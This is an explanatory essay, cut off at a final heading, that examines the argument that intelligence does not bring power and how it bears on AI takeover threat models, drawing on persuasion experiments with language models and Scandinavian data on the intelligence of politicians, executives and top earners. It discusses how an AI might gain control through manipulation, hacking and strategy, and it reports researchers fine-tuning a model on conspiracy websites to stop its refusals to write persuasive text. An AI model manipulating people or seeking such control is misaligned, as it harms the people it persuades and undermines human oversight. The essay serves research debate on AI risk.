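# The objection that smart people do not rule the world, and the replies to it

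## The objection and the argument it makes

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Introductions to the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) often open with this comparison, as Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a disaster as final.) They then argue that if people build something more intelligent than themselves, it could come to dominate them as they dominate other animals. Careful defenders of the comparison include more than brainpower in the explanation. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic, attributes the human advantage over chimpanzees to intelligence and accumulated knowledge together. The institute has long warned of the dangers of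 AI. On this view, an AI would need no magical powers to gain a similar advantage over people.

The objection is based on who holds power among humans. Most of the smartest people do not command armies or run governments, and many have trouble getting grants. If intelligence brought power in the way the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, these people ought to be in charge. Since they are not, the conclusion is that intelligence must matter less for power than the accounts of danger assume.

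### Terms

The word "intelligence" causes confusion because people use it to mean at least two things. One is academic ability, which is skill at abstract reasoning and learning, roughly what IQ tests measure. Another is broad ability, which includes all the mental skills that help people reach goals, so it also covers persuasion, judgement of people, planning and strategy. A physicist may have great academic ability but be very ineffective on a committee.

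Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants, including by getting other people to obey or cooperate. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could do great harm. Most of the threat models discussed here end in a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

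Two statistical terms come up often. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population. About one person in six is more than 1 SD above the average, and only a little more than one in a thousand is more than 3 SD above it. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together in a particular population. Drawing a wider conclusion from a correlation between test scores and income among Swedish men, for example, takes a further argument.

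### How the objection developed

An early academic version of the objection appeared in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued that advanced AI could take over. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, identified a separate assumption in that argument, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the spectacular power that followed the modest growth in brain size that came with humans. Davis answered that a much larger growth in brains, over the evolution of earlier animals, had no such effect. His argument was about species and did not yet address who rules among people.

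Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, came closer to that question in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). The talk is comic and makes many arguments, including some about cats and emus that get the better of cleverer opponents. Two others matter more for the history. The first is that great intelligence need not come with any wish to do anything. The example is a former roommate, the smartest person Cegłowski had ever met, who lay around all day playing computer games. The second is that intelligence is spread across a civilisation and is not a property of single minds. Cegłowski argues that the best chip designers in the world, stranded on an island, would need centuries before they could make a chip.

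A year later, François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network library Keras, put the objection in explicit if-then form. His essay argued that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself, is impossible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the key passages. Chollet reasoned that if the brain were what determined a person's ability to solve problems, the rare people with extreme IQs would lead lives far outside the normal range, solve problems thought unsolvable, and take over the world. They do not, so he concluded that exceptional intelligence does not "on its own" bring proportionally exceptional power.

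The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. This is quite a good answer to the part about unsolvable problems. It doesn't answer the part about taking over the world, which is the core of the objection, because none of the three did that or came close.

In August 2022 Grace published a list of gaps in the case for existential risk from AI. Grace breaks that case into three steps: advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. The objection is to the third step and appears in a section headed "Intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage". Grace writes that intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI may be short of all of these. By one rough estimate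 Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

Grace's most useful addition is a distinction between two easily confused ideas. Suppose Charlotte and David both want control of something. The first idea is that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow, much as money makes money. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will grow even though David starts with more of everything else. A story in which a newly built AI overtakes humanity needs something like the second idea, because humanity owns everything at first. Grace knows of no good theoretical reason to believe the second idea, but still concludes overall that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though Grace does not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly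 likely.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, discussed Chollet's essay in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) and returned to the subject with Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Barak and Edelman added the argument that reasoning power has diminishing returns. The further ahead one plans, the less predictable the world becomes, and the less additional reasoning power helps. They also predicted that if the ability to process information were the key to leading companies or countries, their leaders would score in the top 0.1% of the population on standardised reasoning tests, or about 3 SD above the average. Swedish army test scores put them well below that. Barak and Edelman say they are not sceptical about AI in general, and they expect it to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They mainly doubt whether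 it would have much of an edge as a long-range strategist, and they are also sceptical that superior intelligence would help it much in manipulating people.

People often confuse the objection with a related remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told TIME in January 2024 that "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". LeCun used the same observation to argue that intelligent systems will not want control, whereas the objection is that intelligence would not be enough to get it. In a separate TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he was arguing against Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who according to LeCun expects any more intelligent entity to want to take over.

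These two uses of the observation are in tension. If the smartest people mostly do not care to rule, their absence from high office is little evidence of how they would do if they tried. LeCun's interviewer touched on this in replying that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. The idle roommate is weak evidence for the same reason, since nobody knows what he could have achieved if he had tried.

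The latest prominent statement of the objection is *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post of 16 May 2026 by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026). It starts from a conversation in which Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence can be defined more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts, but then the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

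Patel grants that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks getting better at coding has little to do with getting power, which depends much more on authority and trust.

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers numbers the steps, though Chollet comes close. Put together from their various statements, the argument runs:

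1. The most intelligent people do not hold the most power.
2. If intelligence were a main source of power, they would.
3. So among humans, intelligence is not a main source of power.
4. What holds among humans also holds between humans and a more intelligent AI.
5. So greater intelligence would not by itself give an AI power over humans.

Steps 1 to 3 have a valid logical form: if P then Q, not Q, therefore not P. Steps 4 and 5 apply the result to AI. But the whole argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing in every step, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

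If it means academic ability throughout, premise 1 is very plausible, as Patel's physicists show. But then the conclusion is only that greater academic ability would not by itself give an AI power over humans, and few threat models include the claim that it would. Bostrom's list of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, which Barak and Edelman go through one by one, includes strategy and social manipulation as well as hacking and technology research. Someone can accept the conclusion and still fear an AI that plans, persuades and bargains better than any politician.

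If "intelligence" means broad ability throughout the argument, the conclusion is the one the objector wants, but premise 1 is doubtful. Successful politicians may well be among the best people alive at judging and persuading others, and no IQ test would show it. In the extreme case, "intelligence" simply means a kind of power. MIRI comes close to this usage, applying the word to whatever power does not depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings. Under that definition, the link between intelligence and power is trivial, as MIRI concedes, and the example of physicists cannot refute it.

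An objector equivocates if they establish premise 1 for academic ability and then read the conclusion as a claim about broad ability. The mistake is tempting because each half sounds right on its own.

Barak and Edelman have a reason for reading "smart" as academic ability. They accept that there is more to intelligence than IQ, but argue that AI's main advantage over people would be processing large amounts of information quickly, and that IQ-like scores are the nearest measure of this in humans. Patel's remark about training on coding supports the same reading. If the systems companies build surpass people mainly in academic ability, then an argument about academic ability applies to those systems. Whether they will surpass people only in that respect is a factual question that the objection cannot settle by reasoning alone.

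Critics have gone after each of the three premises:

- **Against premise 1:** powerful people are well above average in intelligence, and further above it if persuasion and the judgement of people count.
- **Against premise 2:** intelligence could be a strong influence on power and the very top people in each could still differ, since luck, ambition and charm also count and many clever people do not want to rule.
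- **Against premise 4:** all humans are close together in intelligence compared with the distance that could open up between humans and AI, and an AI could also think faster and run as many copies at once.

Even if step 3 is right, step 5 depends on premise 4, which assumes that a much larger gap in intelligence would matter no more than the gaps we see between people. That assumption could fail, because something can have little influence over the range in which people vary and still be decisive far outside it. Differences in lung capacity explain little about who becomes president, but no one could become president without lungs. MIRI centres its answer to Chollet on this point, arguing that the failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets did not show that no human could walk on the Moon.

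### A strong form and a weak form

People who say that intelligence is not power may be making a strong claim, that intelligence hardly matters for power, or a weaker one, that it is one input among several. On the weaker claim, a party with less intelligence but more money, more allies or a better starting position can often win.

If the strong form were true, it would undercut any threat model in which AI gains control by out-thinking people. But it is hard to believe as a general claim. One reader of Patel's post asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If intelligence hardly mattered, that person could do so about as easily as anyone else, which nobody believes.

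Few of the writers above hold the strong form without restriction. Cegłowski comes nearest in the jokes, where an overwhelming advantage in intelligence achieves nothing at all, but in the same talk Cegłowski credits civilisation's shared intelligence with everything a lone genius cannot do. Chollet's qualifiers "on its own" and "proportionally" leave room for intelligence to matter a good deal in the right surroundings. Patel holds something close to the strong form only for academic ability in individuals competing for the highest positions. Patel thinks average intelligence matters greatly for whole nations, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better.

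Davis holds the weak form, denying only that more intelligence must bring proportionally more power. Barak and Edelman hold it too. They see diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy and in manipulating people, but expect it to matter a great deal in engineering. Grace also holds the weak form, although one sentence about the lack of evidence that cognitive ability is a large factor in success sounds like the strong form when read alone. The weak form is much easier to defend, and it leaves a takeover possible. But anyone proposing a threat model has to explain how an AI would get the inputs besides intelligence, or how it would manage without them.

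## Academic ability and broad ability

Each of Patel's two definitions of intelligence creates a problem for anyone who links intelligence to power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, powerful people are intelligent whatever they are like, so no fact about them could count against the idea that intelligence brings power. If intelligence is skill with abstract concepts, the link can be tested, and it may turn out to be weak.

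Broad ability falls between the two because it excludes other things that help people reach their goals, such as money, an army or luck.

If ability is measured by results, Stalin belongs near the top of any list, since few people have ever imposed their will on so many. But he got many of those results through a party machine and a secret police, so they can't all be credited to his intelligence. The 1920s are a better test, because he then had rivals of similar standing. He beat Trotsky, who was the more brilliant writer and speaker. That is good evidence that Stalin was unusually skilled at judging colleagues and building alliances, but poor evidence that he was the most intelligent person who ever lived. As one of Patel's readers pointed out, history ran only once, and other accidents could have put a different driven revolutionary in charge.

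Albert Einstein was at or near the top in academic ability but held almost no power. He never sought office, and when Israel offered him its presidency in 1952, he declined, saying he lacked the aptitude and experience for dealing with people. He is hard to place on the goals definition because he reached a remarkable number of his goals, but nearly all of them were in physics. Like Cegłowski's idle roommate, he provides no evidence about what such ability would do for someone who wanted power.

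Another of Patel's readers asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with 10 more IQ points. The question makes sense only on the narrow definition of intelligence, because on the goals definition a more effective president is more intelligent, whatever his IQ score. Readers disagreed. One bet that a smarter Trump would have been much worse at winning power, since pausing to think looks weak on television. Another thought that with 30 extra points he would never have wanted the job.

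The little data there is suggests that intelligence affects winning office and governing differently. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports a correlation of r = 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of US presidents and historians' ratings of their performance. It also cites evidence that the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. Ten more IQ points would therefore probably help a president govern, but might lose some votes. The correlation deserves some suspicion because it rests on only 41 people and on estimates of intelligence rather than test scores, and anyone who estimates a past president's intelligence already knows how the presidency turned out.

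### The broad-ability reply

People who fear superintelligence mostly reject the narrow definition. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that nerds do not run the world. The "intelligence" it warns about is whatever separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. This includes charm, since "charisma isn't a substance produced by your kidneys", as well as an orator's ability to move a crowd and a soldier's aim with a rifle.

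Yudkowsky was already using the line about kidneys in 2007, and he answered two related doubts in a similar way. Some people said that intelligence is no match for a gun, and others asked where an AI would get money. He replied that human brains invented both guns and money.

The reply is that charm, cunning and the judgement of people are also mental skills, so a superintelligence would by definition be better at them than the best humans, unless they were among the few mental skills it lacked. An obscure physicist is therefore not a counterexample, because the claim is about a system that is better at politics than politicians are.

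But the reply depends mostly on its definition of superintelligence. It gives no reason to expect that a system that surpasses people at mathematics and programming will later surpass them at charm. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also asked whether everything that happens in the brain is intelligence. Presumably it isn't, since hunger and grief happen there too. Charisma also depends partly on things outside a person's brain, such as their face, voice or official position, and what the audience already believes.

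Charm and academic ability seem to be less separate in people than the stereotype of the awkward genius suggests. *Validating the charisma-intelligence link*, from CORD, a research centre at Arizona State University, describes a study by Ulrich Jensen and colleagues that CORD calls the first large independent test of whether charisma correlates with measured intelligence. The researchers found that it does, apparently because the symbolic language of charismatic leaders takes a good deal of intelligence to produce. A correlation in people is only weak evidence about machines, which acquire their skills in other ways.

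### Six superpowers and a dog with a bone

Bostrom was more specific about the abilities that would matter. *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

Barak and Edelman sort the list by asking which of these abilities leaders need. They see hacking, technology research and economic productivity as the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, so an AI could excel at all three without being put in charge of anything. They expect AI to help improve AI, but they think better software alone will run into hard limits if progress comes mainly from more computing power. The remaining abilities are social manipulation and strategizing. They argue that intelligence has diminishing returns for strategizing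 over long horizons.

This sorting seems too quick about hacking, because someone who can break into payment systems can have power without leading anybody. Still, it narrows the disagreement. Academic ability plausibly covers four of the six superpowers, and nobody in this debate doubts that AI will be very good at those. The two definitions of intelligence differ mainly on the other two.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation. They argue by analogy that greater intelligence helps little in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. This fits their general view that AI's main advantage will be processing information quickly, which helps little if the listener won't process information at all. But most adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. Parents also do get toys away from children, usually by offering something else.

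Patel's point about training on coding supports the same conclusion. If social skill is a separate ability, training on coding need not improve it, and this can be tested.

### Does persuasiveness rise with general capability?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from a huge body of text. The developer then shapes how they behave, in a stage called post-training. So a model might become more persuasive as a side effect of being larger and more capable, or because somebody trains it to persuade.

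To tell these apart, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models on issues drawn from a set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. A model's effect is the difference in final opinion between the people it tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved people roughly 9 points.

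| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method on companies' own models | +0.6 |
| Training on transcripts of earlier successful persuasion (open models) | +0.3, indistinguishable from zero |
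| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

Size helps, but a tenfold increase in computing power adds less than two points. The researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Post-training mattered more than size. The method of picking among drafts raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

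In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same small model with 835 Americans, who read texts instead of chatting. The model kept refusing to write persuasively, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop the refusals, and then on persuasive arguments. Adding the training on arguments shifted readers' attitudes by 0.30 SD more than the conspiracy training alone. A further stage of training, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing (0.03 SD). Texts by GPT-4, a far more capable model in general, moved readers no more than neutral text did. Oddly, training on examples worked here but failed in the larger study, perhaps partly because people read texts in one and chatted in the other. In both studies, though, training aimed at persuasion made a small model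 clearly more persuasive.

Other results suggest a closer link between persuasiveness and general capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and how well it persuades people in conversations on nine controversial topics, with advanced reasoning models well ahead. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and attribute a substantial rise in political persuasiveness to recent gains in capability. A chat with a model raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of a human advocate. An earlier experiment by the same group with an older model had found no significant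 difference between AI and human persuasion.

The data do not fully support the attribution to capability. Newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as general ability, and a seven-turn conversation has an obvious advantage over a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen and colleagues also found a ranking by developer that fits poorly with their own explanation. xAI's Grok 4 had scored about twice as well as OpenAI's o3 on a very hard expert-level exam when it came out, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in their second experiment. It shifted opinion by 12 points, compared with 19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect of instructions also varied by model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from about 20 points to 11, but the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive.

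The experiments show that persuasiveness rises with general capability, but only loosely. Patel is right that training for one does not automatically improve the other. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because sales teams, charities and campaigns all pay for persuasion, and a developer could make a model more persuasive without making it bigger.

### AI against expert persuaders

Testing whether AI can change the minds of people who resist requires a comparison with the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more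 than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

Next the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the same experiment the researchers slowed some of the AI systems to human typing speed, about 90 seconds a reply, and held them to messages of around 50 words instead of nearly 300. The advantage of these systems over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from -1.7 to +1.6.

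Barak and Edelman were right that the AI's advantage would come from processing information quickly, but wrong to doubt that this would help much with persuasion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very closely. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. At human speed the AI showed no deeper insight into people than a good debater has, and at full speed it did not need deeper insight to be more persuasive. The slow version may understate what a brief AI could do, because the researchers had told it to argue by supplying information, and a limit on length hurts that approach most.

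The same canvassers then tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected over £800,000. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21.

Persuasion in these experiments falls far short of taking over a country. The participants were strangers in a paid online study who typed for a median of 14 minutes and had at most a pound at stake. When the researchers surveyed the participants in the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Getting an official to break the law, or a general to hand over troops, would take much more than briefly changing a stranger's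 opinion on a policy. Still, the results are fairly clear evidence that superior speed and knowledge help with persuading adults.

### Leaders too clever to follow

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a theory that too much intelligence reduces a person's influence. In *Abstracts 1-199*, he summarises it as four models, each of which adds an assumption to the one before.

In the simplest model, influence depends on the share of a group that a person outscores. Someone of average intelligence outscores 50% of people, someone 1 SD higher outscores 84%, and someone 2 SD higher outscores 98%. The gains shrink quickly, and beyond an IQ of about 120 extra intelligence adds almost nothing to a person's influence, though it never reduces it.

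The next assumption is that people cannot follow someone too far above them. Antonakis and colleagues put the limit at about 1 SD. If a leader is z SDs above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group who score below the leader, then the share who score lower but can still follow is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1). This share peaks at 38% when z = 0.5, or an IQ of about 108, and falls to 2% for a leader 3 SDs above the average.

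A leader is also open to criticism from anyone cleverer, and that share of the group is 1 − Φ(z). Subtracting the critics from the people who can follow gives

Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − [1 − Φ(z)],

which is largest at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The best IQ for a leader of an average group is therefore about 119. The last of the four models allows for groups that differ in average intelligence, so that the ideal leader of a physics department is much cleverer than the ideal leader of a street gang. The gap between leader and followers stays between 8 and 20 IQ points.

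Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton, tested the theory on middle managers in multinational companies. Subordinates, peers and bosses rated each manager's leadership, and the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. The researchers predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. The peak was close to that, at about 120, and ratings were falling by the high 120s. But the researchers had complete data on only 171 managers, and given the spread of scores, perhaps a dozen scored high enough to provide much evidence about the decline. The ratings also measured how others saw the managers, and the researchers warn against concluding that very intelligent leaders achieve less. They expect the peak for chief executives to be much higher.

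If this mechanism carried over to AI unchanged, superintelligence would reduce an AI's influence, since hardly anybody could follow a system many SDs above the average person. But the comprehension limit assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say, because, according to Simonton, simplifying sounds condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A politician addressing a crowd has that problem, but a chatbot speaks to each person separately, so it can give a plumber and a professor different versions without either hearing the other's. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message and have everyone accept it, comprehensibility would not matter and the simplest model would apply more generally. Criticism from more intelligent people also stops limiting an AI's influence once nobody is more intelligent than the AI.

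The persuasion experiments fit this better than they fit a comprehension limit. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, though facts about the listener added little. In a later comparison with experts, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If people had struggled to understand the AI, its lead would probably have been smaller among those who knew less. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

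Removing the penalty does not bring unlimited influence. In Simonton's simplest model, a system that already outscores everybody gains no more influence by becoming smarter. But that model counts only rank and leaves out the ability to solve problems that nobody else can. People might well follow a system with that ability.

Even with simpler wording, the theory predicts another obstacle, because followers want a leader who seems like one of them and a very cerebral leader can come across as aloof. An AI is less like its followers than any professor is. Participants in the comparison with experts were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so those experiments cannot show how much this difference matters. Earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but accepting an argument from a machine is a much smaller step than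 accepting a machine as a leader.

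## How intelligent powerful people are, and what that shows

People usually defend premise 1, that the most intelligent people do not hold the most power, with examples such as Einstein or a brilliant roommate. Much better evidence comes from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which for decades gave a reasoning test to most of their young men as part of military service. Researchers have since linked the scores to what those men became. Premise 1 is most plausible if intelligence means academic ability, which is what these tests measure.

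### Swedish politicians

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the Swedish scores to the records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. The scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980, who took the test at 18 or 19. Better results led to more rewarding postings, so the men had a reason to try. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, and each point is roughly half a standard deviation.

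Men in general averaged 5.1, losing candidates for municipal councils 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. This puts mayors 0.68 SD above the population, at an IQ of about 110, and members of parliament about 0.84 SD above it, at an IQ of about 113. The average member of parliament would outscore about four men in five.

Swedish politicians are therefore clearly brighter than the people they represent, but far below the 3 SD above average that Barak and Edelman would have expected if processing information were the key to leadership. The test could not have shown an average of 3 SD, because its top score, 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 SD above the average, about 4% of men. A good engineer and John von Neumann would get the same score. Even a parliament made up entirely of people as intelligent as von Neumann would average 9, which converts to about 2 SD. But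 the actual average of 6.7 is so far below 9 that the parliament can't be made up of geniuses whose scores were capped by the test.

Most of the politicians' advantage comes from something about the individual rather than from family background. Well-connected parents could give a child both a good education and a start in politics, but when Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings, the gap in cognitive scores was still 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population. The politicians' fathers also had incomes much like everyone else's, unlike the fathers of doctors or chief executives.

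The researchers also compared politicians with members of other occupations, using data from 2011 alone, when the politicians' averages were slightly lower.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
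| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |

The leadership score comes from an interview with a psychologist, who rates each conscript's social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. It measures some of what broad ability includes but academic ability does not. The economists score well above members of parliament on the written test but well below them on the interview. Dal Bó and colleagues find this intuitive because, in their view, academics are smart but lack leadership, and so don't lead organisations.

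That explanation works less well for doctors. They have by far the highest cognitive scores in the table and nearly the same leadership scores as members of parliament, yet they practise medicine instead of entering politics. Lawyers and judges are in much the same position. If only these two scores mattered, most members of Sweden's parliament would be doctors. Either success in politics also depends on something that neither score measures, or most doctors prefer medicine to politics.

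The interview is also a rough measure. Only men who scored at least 5 on the written test had an interview, and the psychologist saw the written result beforehand, which could have made the two scores more similar. Even so, the correlation between them is only 0.34, so abstract reasoning at 18 is a fairly poor guide to whether a psychologist will think someone could lead a platoon.

Premise 1 still holds, because the most academically able groups in Sweden do not govern it. But average scores there rise at each step from failed candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. This contradicts a different claim that people often infer from premise 1, that the powerful are intellectually unexceptional.

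### Chief executives

The table shows that executives score higher in bigger companies. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) looked at this more closely in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, using the same kind of military data on 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The three traits they used were the cognitive score, the interview score (which they call noncognitive ability) and height.

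The median chief executive of a large company, meaning one with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets, scored higher than 83% of men for cognitive ability and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. When the three traits were combined, weighted by how well each predicts who becomes a chief executive, the median chief executive ranked above 95% of men. The weights were 58% for the interview, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height, so one extra centimetre of height helps about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

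Height correlates with running a large Swedish company, but abstract reasoning correlates more strongly, and the interview results more strongly still. Patel suspected that extreme power correlates less with reasoning than with height, which seems to be wrong, at least for this kind of power.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits "appear necessary but not sufficient". More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of them were pursuing management careers, more than 100 for every large-company executive. The traits also explain little of executives' pay. Large-company executives made about 12 times as much as the general population, and still about 10 times as much after the researchers adjusted for all three traits.

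High cognitive ability isn't strictly necessary for becoming an executive, because family connections can substitute for high test scores. Executives of family firms run by a founder or an heir scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than executives of firms without a controlling family. Some of that gap is due to family firms being smaller. But an heir also competes for the job with a few relatives instead of candidates from across the country, and a founder doesn't need anyone to appoint him.

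Adams and colleagues cite Wai's estimate that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives went to universities whose entry requirements probably put them in the top 1% of ability. By comparison, only 17% of the Swedish executives scored in the top 4%. The American executives may well be brighter, since their companies are larger on average. But going to a university like Harvard also depends on money and on who one's parents are, so it is a much less direct measure of reasoning ability than a reasoning test.

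### Top earners

If intelligence brought power in the way accounts of AI danger suggest, one might expect the link to stay strong all the way up. But in data on 59,000 Swedish men, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that average cognitive scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly 1 SD above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quoted the study's conclusion that holders of top jobs with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving than those who earn only half those wages".

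Within weeks the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same pattern in Finland and did not find it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) used test scores and earnings for about 336,000 Finnish men, with earnings measured between ages 35 and 45 to match the Swedish study. The two countries look remarkably similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but differ above it. In Finland the average cognitive score rises faster towards the top. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 68th percentile of the test, and men in the top 1% of earnings were at the 80th. About 29% of those top earners had the highest possible score, whereas in Sweden the share with the highest score fell steeply among the top 3% of earners.

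Terviö calls the difference a mystery, and could not think of any economic mechanism that would make two such similar countries differ only at the top. The wage data may be missing some people. Business owners can often take their income as capital gains instead of wages, and if high-ability Swedes do this more than high-ability Finns, fewer of them will appear among Sweden's top wage earners. Another possible explanation is that some future top earners in Sweden did not take the test seriously at 18.

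A later, fuller study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, *Steeper at the Top*, used data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The pattern was nearly the same in both countries, with test scores rising most steeply among the highest earners. Men in the top 1% of earnings scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints the study's abstract.

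Results from two of the three countries now count against a plateau. The Swedish result, which supports one, has not been explained away, but it is a weak basis for conclusions. Whether there is a plateau matters less to the objection than how high top earners score, and the studies roughly agree on that. Top earners in all three countries score, on average, about 1 SD above the average or the median man. That is good but ordinary, since about one person in six scores higher.

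Even this figure depends on the time and place. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) followed half a million Finnish men and found that the labour market's reward for cognitive skill fell between 2001 and 2015, while the reward for extraversion rose.

### What pay and office leave out

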